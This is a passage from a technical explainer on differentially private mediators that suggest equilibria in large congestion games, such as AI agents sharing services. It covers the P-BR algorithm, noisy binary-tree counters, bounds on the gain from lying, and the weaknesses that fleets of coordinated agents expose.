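Without the privacy requirement, the mediator's method is best-response dynamics, a standard way to find an equilibrium. Each agent starts with an action that its type allows. The agents then take turns in a fixed order, and an agent switches to its best action whenever this improves its outcome by at least α, a threshold that the mediator chooses. The process stops when a whole round passes without a switch. No agent can then improve its outcome by α or more by switching alone, so the result is an α-approximate Nash equilibrium.

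In the earlier example with 900 agents and two services, if all 600 flexible agents start on A, then A has 800 users and B has 100. With α set to 0.1, the first flexible agent moves to B because this cuts its delay from 0.444 to 0.112. Each switch slightly reduces the saving from the next. After 140 switches, A has 660 users and B has 240, and the simulation stops because another switch would save only 0.099, which is less than α. The exact equilibrium has 600 users on A and 300 on B.

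It isn't obvious that the process always stops, because each move can raise other agents' costs and cause them to move in turn. The proof that it does relies on a potential function, which goes back to Robert Rosenthal (1973) and to Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley (1996):

$$\Phi(a) = \sum_{e \in E} \sum_{k=1}^{y_e(a)} \ell_e(k)$$

For each facility, Φ adds up the loss with one user, the loss with two users, and so on up to the current number. This sum differs from the agents' total loss, because all y users of a facility incur the loss ℓ(y). Roth (2014), in *Private Equilibrium Computation Yields Truthful Mediators (Part 2)*, remarks that Φ has no clear meaning by itself. It is useful because when one agent moves to reduce its loss, Φ falls by the same amount. If the agent leaves a facility with y users, Φ loses the term ℓ(y), which was the agent's loss there. If it joins a facility that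 had y users, Φ gains the term ℓ(y + 1), which is the agent's new loss.

Φ is never negative, and it is at most mn because each of the m facilities contributes at most n terms, none larger than 1. If every move lowers Φ by at least α, there can be at most mn/α moves. In the example this limit is 18,000, far above the 140 moves the simulation needed, but it holds for any reports and any starting actions.

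The threshold makes the process fast. Rogers and Roth note that finding an exact pure equilibrium of a congestion game is as hard as any problem in PLS, a large class of local-search problems. The number of moves needed to reach an approximate equilibrium grows only in proportion to n.

### Why exact counts give too much away

A simulated agent needs only its own type and the number of users on each facility to decide whether to move. An agent's report can therefore affect the other agents only through these counts. If the counts are exact, however, one agent's report can still completely change another agent's suggestion.

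Suppose a flexible agent late in the order, which would end up on A, claims to be tied to B. It now starts on B, so the initial counts are 799 and 101, and the simulation stops after 139 switches instead of 140. The mediator therefore suggests A instead of B to the 140th flexible agent in the order. One agent's false report has changed the probability that another agent is sent to B from 1 to 0, which joint differential privacy doesn't allow. The agent that lied gets a delay of 0.267 on B instead of 0.367 on A.

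In this example, the lie displaces only one other agent, and the liar gains little more than it could by disobeying. In a game with many equilibria, a lie could change which one the simulation reaches. P-BR prevents this by showing the simulated agents only noisy counts.

### The algorithm step by step

The operator chooses the privacy parameter ε, a failure probability β and the threshold α, and then calculates three numbers:

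$$T = \frac{2mn}{\alpha}, \qquad p = \frac{4m^2 n\sigma}{\alpha^2}, \qquad \varepsilon' = \frac{\varepsilon}{3pm\log(nT)}$$

T limits the total number of moves, p limits the moves of any one agent, and ε′ determines how much noise goes into the counts. The algorithm then runs as follows:

1. Each agent reports a type or stays out.
2. The mediator gives each agent that reported an arbitrary starting action open to its reported type. For every facility it starts a stream of numbers, with a 1 for each agent that starts there.
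3. The agents take turns in a fixed order. At each turn, the mediator uses the noisy counts to estimate what the agent pays now and what it would pay for each alternative. If the cheapest alternative appears to save at least α, the agent switches to it. Otherwise it stays where it is.
4. After each turn, the mediator adds one number to every facility's stream: +1 if the agent has just arrived there, −1 if it has just left, and 0 otherwise. It then updates the noisy counts.
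5. If any agent has moved more than p times, the mediator halts and announces that it has failed.
6. After nT turns, the mediator privately sends each agent its last action.

The simulation has nT turns, which allows T moves even if only one agent moves in each round. The algorithm printed in the 2015 paper has log T in the formula for ε′, but the streams are nT numbers long and the proof uses log(nT).

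The number of possible actions doesn't need to be small. A road network may have an enormous number of routes between two places, but finding the best one is an ordinary shortest-path problem. Rogers and Roth's bounds also don't depend on the number of types.

### Counting with noisy blocks

The noise comes from the Laplace distribution, which is centred on zero and has the density

$$\frac{1}{2b}\,e^{-|z|/b}$$

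The scale b is the average size of the noise. If a true total changes by 1, the probability density of any particular noisy total changes by a factor of at most e^{1/b}. Noise of scale 1/ε′ therefore makes a single total ε′-differentially private if each agent can change it by at most 1.

But the mediator needs a count after every turn, and one arrival affects all later counts. *Streaming Algorithms* (Roth, 2011) describes two simple methods that work badly. One adds fresh noise to every running count. In a stream of a million numbers, the first number affects a million counts, so ε-differential privacy requires noise of scale 1,000,000/ε on each. The other adds noise of scale 1/ε to each number in the stream and sums the results. The final count then contains a million noise terms, which partly cancel and leave a typical error of about 1,400/ε.

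Chan, Shi and Song (2010), in *Private and Continual Release of Statistics*, use a better method, which Cynthia Dwork and three co-authors found independently in the same year. The counter divides the stream into blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and adds noise once to the total of each block. It then builds each running count from as few blocks as possible. Here is a stream of eight turns on one service, with made-up noise for illustration:

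| Turn | Number added | True count | Blocks used (turns) | Noisy count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 2 | +1 | 2 | 1–2 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 1–2, 3 | 2.5 |
| 4 | −1 | 1 | 1–4 | 1.8 |
| 5 | +1 | 2 | 1–4, 5 | 3.0 |
| 6 | +1 | 3 | 1–4, 5–6 | 3.3 |
| 7 | 0 | 3 | 1–4, 5–6, 7 | 4.2 |
| 8 | +1 | 4 | 1–8 | 2.7 |

At turn 7, for example, the block for turns 1–4 has a true total of 1 and noise of +0.8, the block for turns 5–6 has a total of 2 and noise of −0.5, and turn 7 alone has a total of 0 and noise of +0.9. The noisy count is 1.8 + 1.5 + 0.9 = 4.2.

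Each number in the stream belongs to only four blocks, one of each length. The arrival at turn 5 belongs to the blocks for turn 5, turns 5–6, turns 5–8 and turns 1–8. Each count adds up at most three blocks. In a stream of a million numbers, each number belongs to at most 20 blocks and each count uses at most 19. Adding noise of scale 20/ε to every block is then enough, and the typical error of a count is below 125/ε.

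Later work has improved this counter only modestly. Its error varies from turn to turn because the number of blocks in a count equals the number of ones in the binary form of the turn. For example, turn 7 (binary 111) uses three blocks and turn 8 (binary 1000) uses one. *A Smooth Binary Mechanism for Efficient Private Continual Observation* (Andersson and Pagh, 2023) makes the error the same at every turn and reduces its variance by a factor of about 4, using Gaussian instead of Laplace noise. *The Binary Tree Mechanism is Optimal for Differentially Private Continual Counting* (Bairaktari, Dahl and Larsen, 2026) proves that no counter with δ = 0 can improve on the worst-case error of the Laplace version by more than a constant factor, even if it sees the whole stream in advance. This limits how much a better counter could improve P-BR, but it doesn't rule out a better mediator that uses another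 kind of noise or finds an equilibrium in a different way.

### How often one agent can move

The more often an agent moves, the more traces it leaves in the streams, and the more noise the mediator needs to hide them. The total limit T does not bound each agent's moves tightly enough, because it grows with the number of agents. T alone would allow a single agent to make a large share of the moves, but the largeness of the game rules this out.

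Let E be the largest error in any noisy count. An agent's cost depends on at most m counts, and miscounting by one user changes a loss by at most σ, so the agent's estimated cost is off by at most Δ = mσE. When an agent moves to the action with the lowest estimated cost, its true cost is therefore within 2Δ of the lowest available. It moves again only when another action appears to lower its cost by at least α.

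Apart from changes in the noise, only moves by other agents can create such a saving. Each move changes the number of users on any facility by at most one. It can make the agent's current action worse and an alternative better, but facilities shared by both actions cancel out, so the possible saving grows by at most mσ per move. In the two-service example, an agent that moves from B to A raises the delay on A by 1/1800 and lowers the delay on B by 1/900. The possible saving for agents on A therefore grows by 0.0017, within the limit of mσ = 0.0022.

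After an agent moves, the others must therefore make roughly α/(mσ) moves before it moves again. Kearns and colleagues allow for the noise by requiring α to exceed 4Δ, and put the gap at no less than half this figure. Their calculation omits the noise in the agent's second decision. Including it means that α must be at least 8Δ, but the gap is still at least α/(2mσ). Dividing the total number of moves by the gap gives

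$$p = \frac{2mn/\alpha}{\alpha/(2m\sigma)} = \frac{4m^2 n\sigma}{\alpha^2}$$

T is 2mn/α rather than mn/α because of the same allowance for noise. A move that appears to save α may really save only α − 2Δ, which is still more than half of α.

If one agent's effect on a facility shrinks in proportion to 1/n, as it does when delay depends on the fraction of agents using a service, then nσ is constant and p doesn't grow with the number of agents. Each agent in a game of nine million makes no more moves than in a game of 900, so the counts need no more noise, apart from logarithmic factors.

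### From noisy counts to private suggestions

Noisy counts alone don't establish joint differential privacy, because the mediator's output is a list of suggestions. The link is a result known as the billboard lemma. Suppose a differentially private algorithm computes some message o from everyone's reports and posts it on a public billboard, and each agent's suggestion is a function of its own report and the message:

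$$\text{suggestion to agent } i = \theta(\tau_i, o)$$

If the message is (ε, δ)-differentially private, the list of suggestions is (ε, δ)-jointly differentially private.

This is because, for any agent i, the suggestions to all the other agents depend only on those agents' reports and on o, so agent i's report can affect them only through o. That report barely changes the distribution of o, and anything computed from o without using the report again depends on the report no more strongly than o does.

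The lemma has uses outside congestion games. In an auction described in *Private Matchings and Allocations* (2013), the message is the history of prices, and each bidder can use that history and its own valuations to work out what it receives. *Coordination Complexity* (2015) applies the lemma to any protocol in which a central party broadcasts one signal and each agent chooses its action based on the signal and its own data.

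In P-BR, the message is the full record of noisy block totals. An agent that knew this record, its starting action and its place in the order could replay its part of the simulation. At each turn, it could work out the noisy counts, estimate the cost of each of its actions and see whether it would have moved. The mediator suggests the action the agent last moved to. In practice, the mediator does this calculation itself and need not publish the record.

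It remains to check that the record is differentially private. This requires comparing the probability of a particular record under two different reports from agent i. Because the record is the same in both cases, the other agents see the same noisy counts at every turn and make the same moves, so only agent i's entries in the streams can differ. Agent i moves at most p times under either report, so the differences occur in at most 2p turns and, with m facilities, in at most 2pm entries. Each entry belongs to about log(nT) + 1 blocks, so Kearns and colleagues bound the total difference in the block totals by 3pm log(nT). They define ε′ so that multiplying it by this bound gives exactly ε.

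Chan and colleagues had proved privacy for a single counter whose input stream is fixed in advance. P-BR needs m counters at once, and their input streams depend on the noise, because each noisy count influences who moves next. Comparing the two reports turn by turn, with the earlier part of the record held fixed, handles both differences.

### How α balances noise against accuracy

At the end of a successful run, no agent appears able to save α by moving. An apparent saving can differ from the true one by at most 2Δ, so the suggestions form an η-approximate Nash equilibrium with

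$$\eta \le \alpha + 2\Delta$$

A small α makes the first term small but lets agents move more often, which calls for more noise and so increases Δ. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the counts are off by about pm/ε. Substituting the formula for p gives

$$\Delta = m\sigma E \approx m\sigma \cdot \frac{pm}{\varepsilon} \approx \frac{m^4 n\sigma^2}{\alpha^2\varepsilon}$$

Halving α therefore quadruples Δ. The best compromise makes the two terms about equal, which means that α³ is about m⁴nσ²/ε. With this choice, Kearns and colleagues show that P-BR computes an η-approximate Nash equilibrium with probability at least 1 − β, where

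$$\eta = \tilde{O}\left(\left(\frac{m^4 n\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}\right)^{1/3}\right)$$

If σ is 1/n, the fraction becomes m⁴/(nε), which goes to zero as the number of agents grows. Similarly, an error of 1,000 in a user count hardly matters for a service with two million users, though it would make a service with 2,000 users impossible to assess.

The operator also has to choose ε, which affects both η and the gain from lying. Balancing these two effects gives the fourth-root bound on η′.

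Rogers and Roth's earlier bound is better when each agent uses only a few facilities. If L is the largest number of facilities in any action, their η is about L(mnσ²/ε)^{1/3}, again ignoring logarithms. This is smaller than the 2015 bound by a factor of m/L. For AI agents that each need at most two of 50 available services, the factor is 25.

### When the algorithm fails

P-BR halts without giving any suggestions if an agent moves more than p times. The analysis shows that this can't happen while the errors in the counts stay within E, so the probability of a halt is at most β. The mediator must still enforce the limit, because the noise is only large enough to hide p moves per agent.

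A halt could reveal something about an agent, since one report may decide whether the simulation reaches the limit. The algorithm therefore satisfies (ε, β)-joint differential privacy rather than the stricter version with δ = 0. If the operator runs it again, the privacy losses add up because the second run uses the same reports.

A failure can also go unnoticed. If the noise is unusually large but no agent exceeds p moves, the mediator sends suggestions as usual, and some agents could gain much more than η by ignoring them. The probability β covers this case too.

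### The two services with noisy counts

As an illustration, suppose the 600 flexible agents again start on A, α is 0.1, and the noise never changes a count by more than 5 users. Then Δ is 0.011, and α is more than eight times as large.

A flexible agent on A compares the noisy delays on the two services. Errors of up to 5 users can change its apparent saving from switching by at most 0.0083. Agents therefore keep switching while the true saving is above 0.1083, and none switches once it is below 0.0917. The simulation ends after 135 to 145 switches, with 655 to 665 agents on A. An agent on A could then save at most 0.107 by disobeying, which is below the general limit of α + 2Δ = 0.122.

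Agents near the 140th place in the order may now end up on either service, depending on the noise. A lie that shifts a count by one user no longer determines which service they get. It only changes their chances, by an amount that depends on the scale of the noise.

An agent's position in the order still affects its delay. Flexible agents with early turns go to B, where the delay is about 0.27, and the rest stay on A, where it is about 0.37. The operator should therefore set the order without looking at the reports, for example by drawing lots. A smaller α would narrow the gap between the services but would need more noise.

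The general limits are much higher than this example needs. The formulas give T = 36,000 and p = 1,600, but the simulation takes about 140 moves and no agent moves more than once. The mediator can't reduce the noise for an easy case, because the amount of noise would then depend on the reports. Noise large enough to hide 1,600 moves would make counts of at most 900 users useless, so the guarantee requires far more agents than this example has.

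### What the operator must know

The operator must know the loss function of every facility, because the simulation uses it to estimate losses and the noise depends on σ. The operator must also know the number of agents and the actions available to each type. The loss functions can be approximate. If each is off by at most 0.02, an agent's possible gain from disobeying rises by at most 0.02m, or 0.04 with two services. For AI agents that share computing services, the operator could estimate these functions from past response times, provided the services still behave as they did before.

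The agents have to trust the mediator to draw the noise properly, keep it secret and run the simulation as described. An operator could favour some agents by giving them early turns or leaving out the noise, and an agent that sees only its own suggestion could not tell. If the mediator published the noisy record, each agent could check that its suggestion follows from it, but still could not check that the record was properly computed from the reports.

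The operator doesn't need a prior over the agents' types, because the algorithm doesn't depend on what agents usually want. Suppose 500 agents are tied to B, 200 are tied to A and 200 are flexible, as in the earlier example of a wrong prior. If the flexible agents start on A, they all stay there, and if they start on B, all 200 move to A, because even the last one to move saves about 0.33. Noise as small as in the illustration wouldn't change either result, and the operator could use the same settings as before.

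## How many agents the guarantee needs

The operator of P-BR has to choose ε to balance the accuracy of the suggestions against the gain from lying. The best balance determines how fast the guarantee improves as the number of agents grows.

### The rate

Under P-BR, an agent that deviates alone from good behaviour gains at most

$$\eta' \le \eta + m\varepsilon + 2m\beta$$

Here m takes the place of U. The failure probability β counts twice because it also serves as the δ of joint differential privacy. Since η is about (m⁴nσ²/ε)^{1/3}, the first two terms balance when ε is about (mnσ²)^{1/4}, leaving out logarithms. With β small enough not to matter, Kearns and colleagues arrive at

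$$\eta' = \tilde{O}\left(\left(m^3\,\lambda^2\, n\,\log^2(1/\lambda)\right)^{1/4}\right)$$

Because of the factor n, adding agents makes the bound worse if λ stays the same. Each simulated agent may then have to move more often, and hiding more moves takes more noise. The guarantee improves only if each agent's effect on the others shrinks fast enough as agents join. This happens when λ is 1/n, and the bound is then m^{3/4}/n^{1/4}, as given at the start, apart from constants and logarithms. Because of the logarithms, halving the bound takes somewhat more than 16 times as many agents.

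The number of facilities matters more than this formula suggests. If one extra user changes the loss on a facility by 1/n, then σ is 1/n but λ is m/n, and the bound grows as m^{5/4}. Doubling the number of services then takes 32 times as many agents to keep the same guarantee. The earlier bound of Rogers and Roth depends on L, the largest number of facilities in any action. With σ = 1/n, it is

$$\eta' = O\left(L\,(\log n)^{5/8}\,(m/n)^{1/4}\right)$$

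If L stays fixed, doubling the number of services only doubles the number of agents needed.

### How much one agent may matter

One agent's effect doesn't have to be as small as 1/n. With m fixed, the 2015 bound goes to zero whenever

$$\sigma = o\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}\,\log n}\right)$$

which means that σ times √n log n must itself go to zero. The 2013 condition is almost the same, with (log n)^{3/4} in place of log n.

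Suppose the loss on a service climbs evenly from 0 to 1 over a range of w users, so that σ = 1/w. The condition then requires w to grow faster than √n log n. For a million agents, √n log n is about 14,000 (with natural logarithms), so the loss rises much too steeply if a service goes from idle to unusable over a few hundred users.

However, the bound shrinks very slowly if σ barely meets the condition. For example, if σ shrinks as n^{−0.6}, the bound shrinks as n^{−0.05}, so halving it takes about a million times as many agents.

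### Numbers for two services

The Õ notation hides constants, and in this case they are large. Kearns and colleagues give no worked example, but their appendix contains an explicit condition on the threshold α:

$$\alpha^3 > 48\sqrt{8}\;\frac{m^4 n \sigma^2 \log^2\!\left(\frac{2mn}{\alpha\beta}\right)}{\varepsilon}$$

This comes from requiring α > 4Δ, where Δ is the largest error in an estimated cost. At the limit, 2Δ equals α/2, so η is at most 1.5α and η′ is at most 1.5α + mε + 2mβ. The table below is a fresh calculation from these formulas, with m = 2, σ = 1/n, β = 0.01, natural logarithms, and the ε that makes the total smallest:

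| Agents | α | ε | Bound on the gain, η′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 5.85 | 1.46 | 11.7 |
| 1 million | 1.35 | 0.34 | 2.74 |
| 10 million | 0.81 | 0.20 | 1.66 |
| 100 million | 0.48 | 0.12 | 1.01 |
| 1 billion | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.61 |
| 10 billion | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.38 |
| 1 trillion | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.16 |

An agent that uses both services has a cost of at most 2, so a bound of 2.74 at a million agents is uninformative. The bound drops below 2 at about 4.3 million agents. If each agent uses only one service, as in the example with 900 agents, its cost is at most 1, and the bound drops below 1 only at a little over 100 million agents. The 2013 constants give a somewhat better bound in that case, 0.44 at a billion agents.

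Other readings of the formula mostly make the numbers worse. Using base-2 logarithms, which suit a counter built from doubling blocks, raises the figure at a billion agents from 0.61 to 0.73. Using the stricter condition α ≥ 8Δ instead, which allows for noise in both of an agent's decisions, raises it to 0.63. The logarithm in the condition is also based on counter streams of length T, but the streams have length nT.

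### What a weak bound means in practice

The actual gain can be far smaller than these bounds. With a million agents in the same proportions as before, two thirds of them flexible and all the flexible ones starting on A, α is 1.35. No switch between the two services can save more than 1, so no simulated agent moves and the mediator suggests that everyone keep their starting action. A flexible agent could then gain 0.33 by going to B. Lying would add nothing, because it would not change anyone else's suggestion, so the true maximum gain is about an eighth of the bound.

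But the same example also shows a problem with the mediator itself. The formulas that produce the bound also set the noise and the threshold, and with these settings the mediator gives no useful advice to a million agents. An operator could choose a lower threshold and much less noise, and the suggestions might be good. In the earlier illustration with 900 agents, nobody could gain more than 0.107 by disobeying when errors were at most five users. With those changes, however, the theorem would no longer usefully limit the gain from lying, so the operator would have to rely on tests or simulations.

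More accurate counters would help a little. *Constant matters* (2022) points out that the standard counter's error had been analysed only up to constants, and derives much tighter limits for a different counter. In the condition on α, the size of the noise enters in the same way as 1/n, so a counter with a tenth of the error helps about as much as ten times as many agents. Such a counter would divide the bound by roughly 1.8. The error cannot be made to grow more slowly with the length of the stream, because known counters already match the lower bounds that Bairaktari and colleagues prove for δ = 0 and for small constant values of δ.

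### Could another method do much better?

Kearns and colleagues also prove a limit in the other direction. Consider games with n players, two actions each and a largeness of order 1/n. If a mechanism satisfies joint differential privacy with ε bounded by a constant and δ going to zero, then in some of these games its suggestions can't be a better than η-approximate equilibrium with

$$\eta = \Omega\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n \log n}}\right)$$

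where Ω means "at least this order of magnitude". The result even covers coarse correlated equilibrium, a weaker condition than correlated equilibrium under which agents must decide whether to deviate before they see their suggestions.

The proof uses a mediator to answer questions about a database of private bits. Each player in one group holds one bit and gets a payoff of 1 for playing it. Each of the other players has a payoff that depends on the fraction of some subset of the first group that plays 1. Their best actions encode that fraction in binary, with about log n players per subset, so the mediator's suggestions to them give approximate answers for many subsets at once. Joint differential privacy makes these answers private with respect to the bits. But earlier work showed that sufficiently accurate answers to enough such questions reveal most of the database, so the answers must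 contain errors of about 1/√n, and the equilibrium must be correspondingly inexact.

This game isn't a congestion game, because agents that share a facility all affect each other, while here the first group affects the second but is unaffected by what anyone else does. The lower bound therefore doesn't rule out a better private algorithm for congestion games. It also doesn't apply to methods that give agents an incentive to be honest without using privacy. Rogers and Roth list as an open question whether any method can remove the approximation altogether.

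With ε held constant, P-BR's η shrinks as n^{−1/3}, while the lower bound shrinks as about n^{−1/2}. Closing this gap might not help with honesty, though. Suppose an algorithm for congestion games had an η of about 1/(ε√n), the rate Kearns and colleagues achieve for correlated equilibria in general large games. Adding the gain from lying, which is proportional to ε, and choosing the best ε would again give n^{−1/4}. Improving on this rate would require an algorithm that loses less accuracy as ε shrinks, or a better argument for honesty.

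### Infinitely many agents

Another way to study large games is to replace the agents with a continuous flow in which each agent is negligible. The traffic researcher John Wardrop introduced this model in 1952. In a Wardrop equilibrium, every agent uses an action with the lowest cost available to it. For the two services, this puts two thirds of the flow on A and one third on B.

In *Convergence and Correlation in Large Games* (2023), Koessler, Scarsini and Tomala study what a mediator can add in this limit. They assume that everyone knows the types and that the potential function is convex, which it is in congestion games whose costs never fall as load rises. Every correlated equilibrium is then a random choice among Wardrop equilibria, which all have the same costs. In finite games, the benefit of correlated advice therefore goes to zero as every agent's weight does.

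A mediator can still help agents that don't know each other's types to find the equilibrium.

Convexity is essential. One example is a bar that is pleasant when half the population goes and unpleasant when it is empty or packed. In each of its three Wardrop equilibria, everyone has a cost of 1. A mediator can lower the average to 2/3 by advising half the population to go with probability 2/3 and advising everyone to stay home otherwise.

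Koessler and colleagues give no rate of convergence, but Cominetti, Scarsini and colleagues (2020) give one in *Approximation and Convergence of Large Atomic Congestion Games*. Let w be the largest share of the total load from any one agent. If the slope of every cost function stays between two positive constants and changes smoothly, the loads in any Nash equilibrium are within θ√w of the Wardrop loads, where θ depends on the game. For the two services θ is 2.5, so with a million equal agents the equilibrium loads differ from the Wardrop loads by at most 0.25% of the total load.

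This also helps limit what an agent can gain by lying, even when the mediator adds no noise. Cominetti and colleagues also bound how far the Wardrop loads move when the agents' types change, and for one false report among a million the bound is less than 0.3% of the total. Suppose a mediator computes an exact Nash equilibrium of the two-service game from the reports, without noise. Adding up the bounds, a single lie can shift the loads by at most 0.8% of the total, so the liar can gain at most about 0.008, compared with a bound of 2.74 for P-BR with the same million agents. The gain is small because there is essentially one equilibrium when costs rise steadily with load, so a liar can't steer the mediator towards a different one.

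Privacy matters most in games with several equilibria that suit different agents, like the two data formats, where costs fall as more agents join. It may also matter where costs are nearly flat. Cominetti and colleagues construct a small road network in which the gap between the Nash and Wardrop loads grows without limit as the slope of one cost function approaches zero. Many computing services are somewhat similar, since their response times hardly change until they are nearly full. Without noise, the mediator also no longer keeps the reports private.

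All these limits require each agent's weight to approach zero, which a large number of agents doesn't guarantee. *In Congestion Games, Taxes Achieve Optimal Approximation* (2021) warns that convergence may take a very large number of agents, so the continuous model is a risky substitute for the finite one. Koessler and colleagues mention earlier examples of congestion games with many players where correlated advice stays valuable because a few players keep a fixed share of the load. A firm that runs a tenth of all the agents could be such a player, which is a reason to count owners instead of agents.

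The number of agents active at once also matters. Suppose a million AI agents have accounts with a service, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of sending a request in any given second. About ten requests arrive per second, give or take three. Cominetti and colleagues show that loads in such games approach a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare independent events, rather than a constant. For a decision that depends on congestion in that second, the game therefore has about ten agents.

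### Hard limits and gradual throttling

Whether a real service meets the largeness condition depends mostly on what happens when it fills up. If a service crashes for everyone once it has more than C users, then

$$\sigma = \ell(C+1) - \ell(C) = 1 - 0 = 1$$

This is true whether C is ten or ten million. Since σ doesn't shrink, the bound on η′ grows with the number of agents, so the guarantee never applies.

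The operator of the service can change this by refusing requests at random when there are too many. If y users compete for C places, each is refused with probability 1 − C/y, and one can take this probability as the loss. The largest jump in the loss is still at the limit, but it is now only 1/(C + 1). If capacity grows in proportion to the number of agents, σ shrinks as 1/n and the game is large again. The service still handles C users, and random refusal only changes how the failures are shared among them all.

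Gradual slowing works too. If the delay climbs evenly over the last w users before the limit, σ is 1/w. The service then slows down some agents that it could have handled at full speed, so the operator will want to keep w small. But the guarantee needs more agents when w is smaller. If w is a tenth of n, σ is 10/n, and the same bound requires 100 times as many agents as it would with σ = 1/n.

### Roads, APIs, chargers and cloud capacity

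A rough test for a particular deployment is to calculate (mnσ²)^{1/4}. This is Rogers and Roth's bound as a share of the largest possible cost, without constants or logarithms. If the result is near 1 or above it, the guarantee has no chance of being informative. The numbers in this table are illustrative guesses, not measurements:

| Deployment | n | m | σ | (mnσ²)^{1/4} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City roads at rush hour | 200,000 | 10,000 | 1/2,000 | 4.7 |
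| Two APIs that fail for everyone above 6,000 users | 10,000 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| The same APIs with random refusals | 10,000 | 2 | 1/6,001 | 0.15 |
| Four charging points | 20 | 4 | 1/5 | 1.3 |
| Five cloud regions | 1,000,000 | 5 | 1/200,000 | 0.11 |

Roads are the standard example of a large congestion game, but the guarantee is weak for them. One driver hardly affects another, but each road segment carries only a few thousand cars, however big the city is. As a city grows, it gains drivers and segments while σ stays about the same, so the bound gets worse. The bound would improve only if the extra drivers shared the same number of wider roads.

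Each car that joins a queue at a charging point adds one full charging session to the wait. The value of 1/5 comes from treating a wait of five sessions as the worst possible outcome. Adding cars only makes the queues longer, so this game never becomes large in the sense the guarantee requires. Small groups of AI agents, including the seven in one experiment on overload, have the same problem.

The two rows for APIs (interfaces through which programs send requests to a service) differ only in the refusal rule, so comparing them shows how much that rule matters. The cloud regions do best, assuming that delay in each region rises evenly up to 200,000 jobs. Even there, the constants and logarithms multiply the figure by about 54, which puts the bound at nearly six times the largest possible delay. If delays keep rising steadily with load, Cominetti and colleagues' bounds, which need no noise,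 give the cloud operator better grounds for expecting honest reports than the guarantee for P-BR does.

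## When one owner or one model stands behind many agents

The guarantee of good behaviour covers only the case where one agent deviates while all the others report honestly and follow their advice. But a million AI agents may amount to far fewer than a million independent players. One firm can run thousands of agents and instruct them all at once. A user with a single agent can register a hundred more that don't exist. Owners who have never met can also run their agents on the same language model, so their agents may all make the same mistake.

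### A fleet of 90 among 900

In the two-service example, suppose one firm owns 90 of the 600 flexible agents and cares about their total delay. Suppose also that the mediator computes an exact equilibrium without noise. If the firm reports honestly and its agents get typical advice, 60 of them go to A and 30 to B. Each has a delay of 0.333, and the firm can't lower the total by moving any of them.

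In this example, a single agent can't gain by lying, but the firm can. It claims that all 90 of its agents are tied to B, so the mediator sends 600 of the other agents to A and 210 to B. The firm then moves 30 of its agents to A. The delay rises to 0.35 on A and falls to 0.30 on B, where the firm still has 60 agents, so the firm's average delay drops by 5%, to 0.317. The other 810 agents together lose twice as much as the firm gains.

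The 30 agents on A are worse off than if the firm had been honest. An independent agent would not make this sacrifice, and the definition of Nash equilibrium does not cover it because the definition includes only moves that agents make for their own benefit. In this game the saving is proportional to the fleet's share, so a firm with 1% of the agents could save at most 0.5%.

### A bound for groups

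Joint differential privacy gives some protection against groups as well. Changing one report changes the distribution of the other agents' suggestions only slightly, so k reports can be changed one at a time and the effects added up. *Private Counting of Distinct and k-Occurring Items in Time Windows* (2022) gives the standard formula for this "group privacy": after k changes, ε becomes kε and δ becomes

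$$\delta_k = \delta\,\frac{e^{k\varepsilon} - 1}{e^{\varepsilon} - 1}$$

Pai and Roth note that ordinary differential privacy limits what a coalition can gain by lying, because it implies group privacy. *Bayesian Mechanism Design with Efficiency, Privacy, and Approximate Truthfulness* (2014) uses group privacy in the same way for mechanisms that rely on a prior. When the mediator is weak, coalition members can also disobey its advice together. The bound below is newly derived by adding group privacy to the single-agent proof of Kearns and colleagues.

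Let C be a group of k agents and i one of its members, and suppose everyone outside the group behaves well. Define h as the best payoff agent i could get if it knew all the outsiders' actions and could choose the actions of the whole group:

$$h(a_{-C}) = \max_{b_C} u(\tau_i, (b_C, a_{-C}))$$

If the group is honest and the mediator succeeds, agent i's suggestion is within η of its best reply to everyone else. To do as well as h, it would also need the other k − 1 members to change their actions to suit it, and each such change is worth at most λ to agent i. Allowing for failures of the mediator,

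$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim M(\tau)}[u(\tau_i, a)] \ge \mathbb{E}_{a \sim M(\tau)}[h(a_{-C})] - \eta - (k-1)\lambda - U\beta$$

Now let the group report anything it likes, and call the new list of reports τ′. Since h depends only on the outsiders' actions, group privacy gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim M(\tau)}[h(a_{-C})] \ge \mathbb{E}_{a \sim M(\tau')}[h(a_{-C})] - U(k\varepsilon + \delta_k)$$

However the members pool and use their suggestions, agent i can't get more than h. No member can therefore gain more than

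$$\eta + (k-1)\lambda + U(k\varepsilon + \delta_k + \beta)$$

A cruder argument counts the effect of the other members' moves twice, once under honesty and once under the deviation, and gives the safe but looser bound η + 2(k − 1)λ + U(kε + δ_k + β). The difference is usually unimportant because kε is the largest term. With k = 1, both bounds reduce to the single-agent theorem. The fleet's total gain is at most k times the bound for one member.

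In the earlier example, with ε = 0.05, the bound for one agent was 0.072. If λ is 0.001, the bound is 0.28 for a group of five and 0.54 for a group of ten. For a group of 20, it exceeds 1, the largest possible gain, so it is uninformative.

### How large a fleet the mediator can tolerate

If the number of facilities is fixed and σ is 1/n, P-BR balances accuracy against honesty by setting ε on the order of n^{−1/4}. For a fleet of k agents, the term kε is then about k/n^{1/4}, so the bound is useful only while k is well below n^{1/4}. With a million agents, n^{1/4} is about 32, and a fleet of 10,000, or 1% of the agents, makes kε about 316.

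Adding agents makes this worse if the firm keeps its 1% share, because kε then grows as n^{3/4}. The constants also matter. With two services and a billion agents, the bound was 0.61 for a single agent, but for a group of four it is already above 1, the largest possible delay on one service.

Cummings and colleagues achieve a total error of order n^{−1/3} in their wider class of games. Their ε can't be larger than that, so the same argument protects against groups much smaller than n^{1/3}, which is 100 when there are a million agents.

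An operator who expects fleets can choose a smaller ε. Balancing η against kε instead of ε gives

$$\varepsilon \approx \frac{1}{n^{1/4}k^{3/4}}, \qquad \text{bound} \approx \left(\frac{k}{n}\right)^{1/4}$$

again without constants and logarithms. The bound now depends on the fleet's share of the agents and not on its absolute size. A million agents in fleets of 10,000 give about the same protection as 100 independent agents. For a 1% share the formula gives 0.32, and the omitted factors are large enough to make that uninformative.

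The actual gain can again be far smaller than the bound, as in the two-service game, where the saving is 0.5%. But when a game has several very different equilibria, a fleet may be able to choose among them.

### Agents that do not exist

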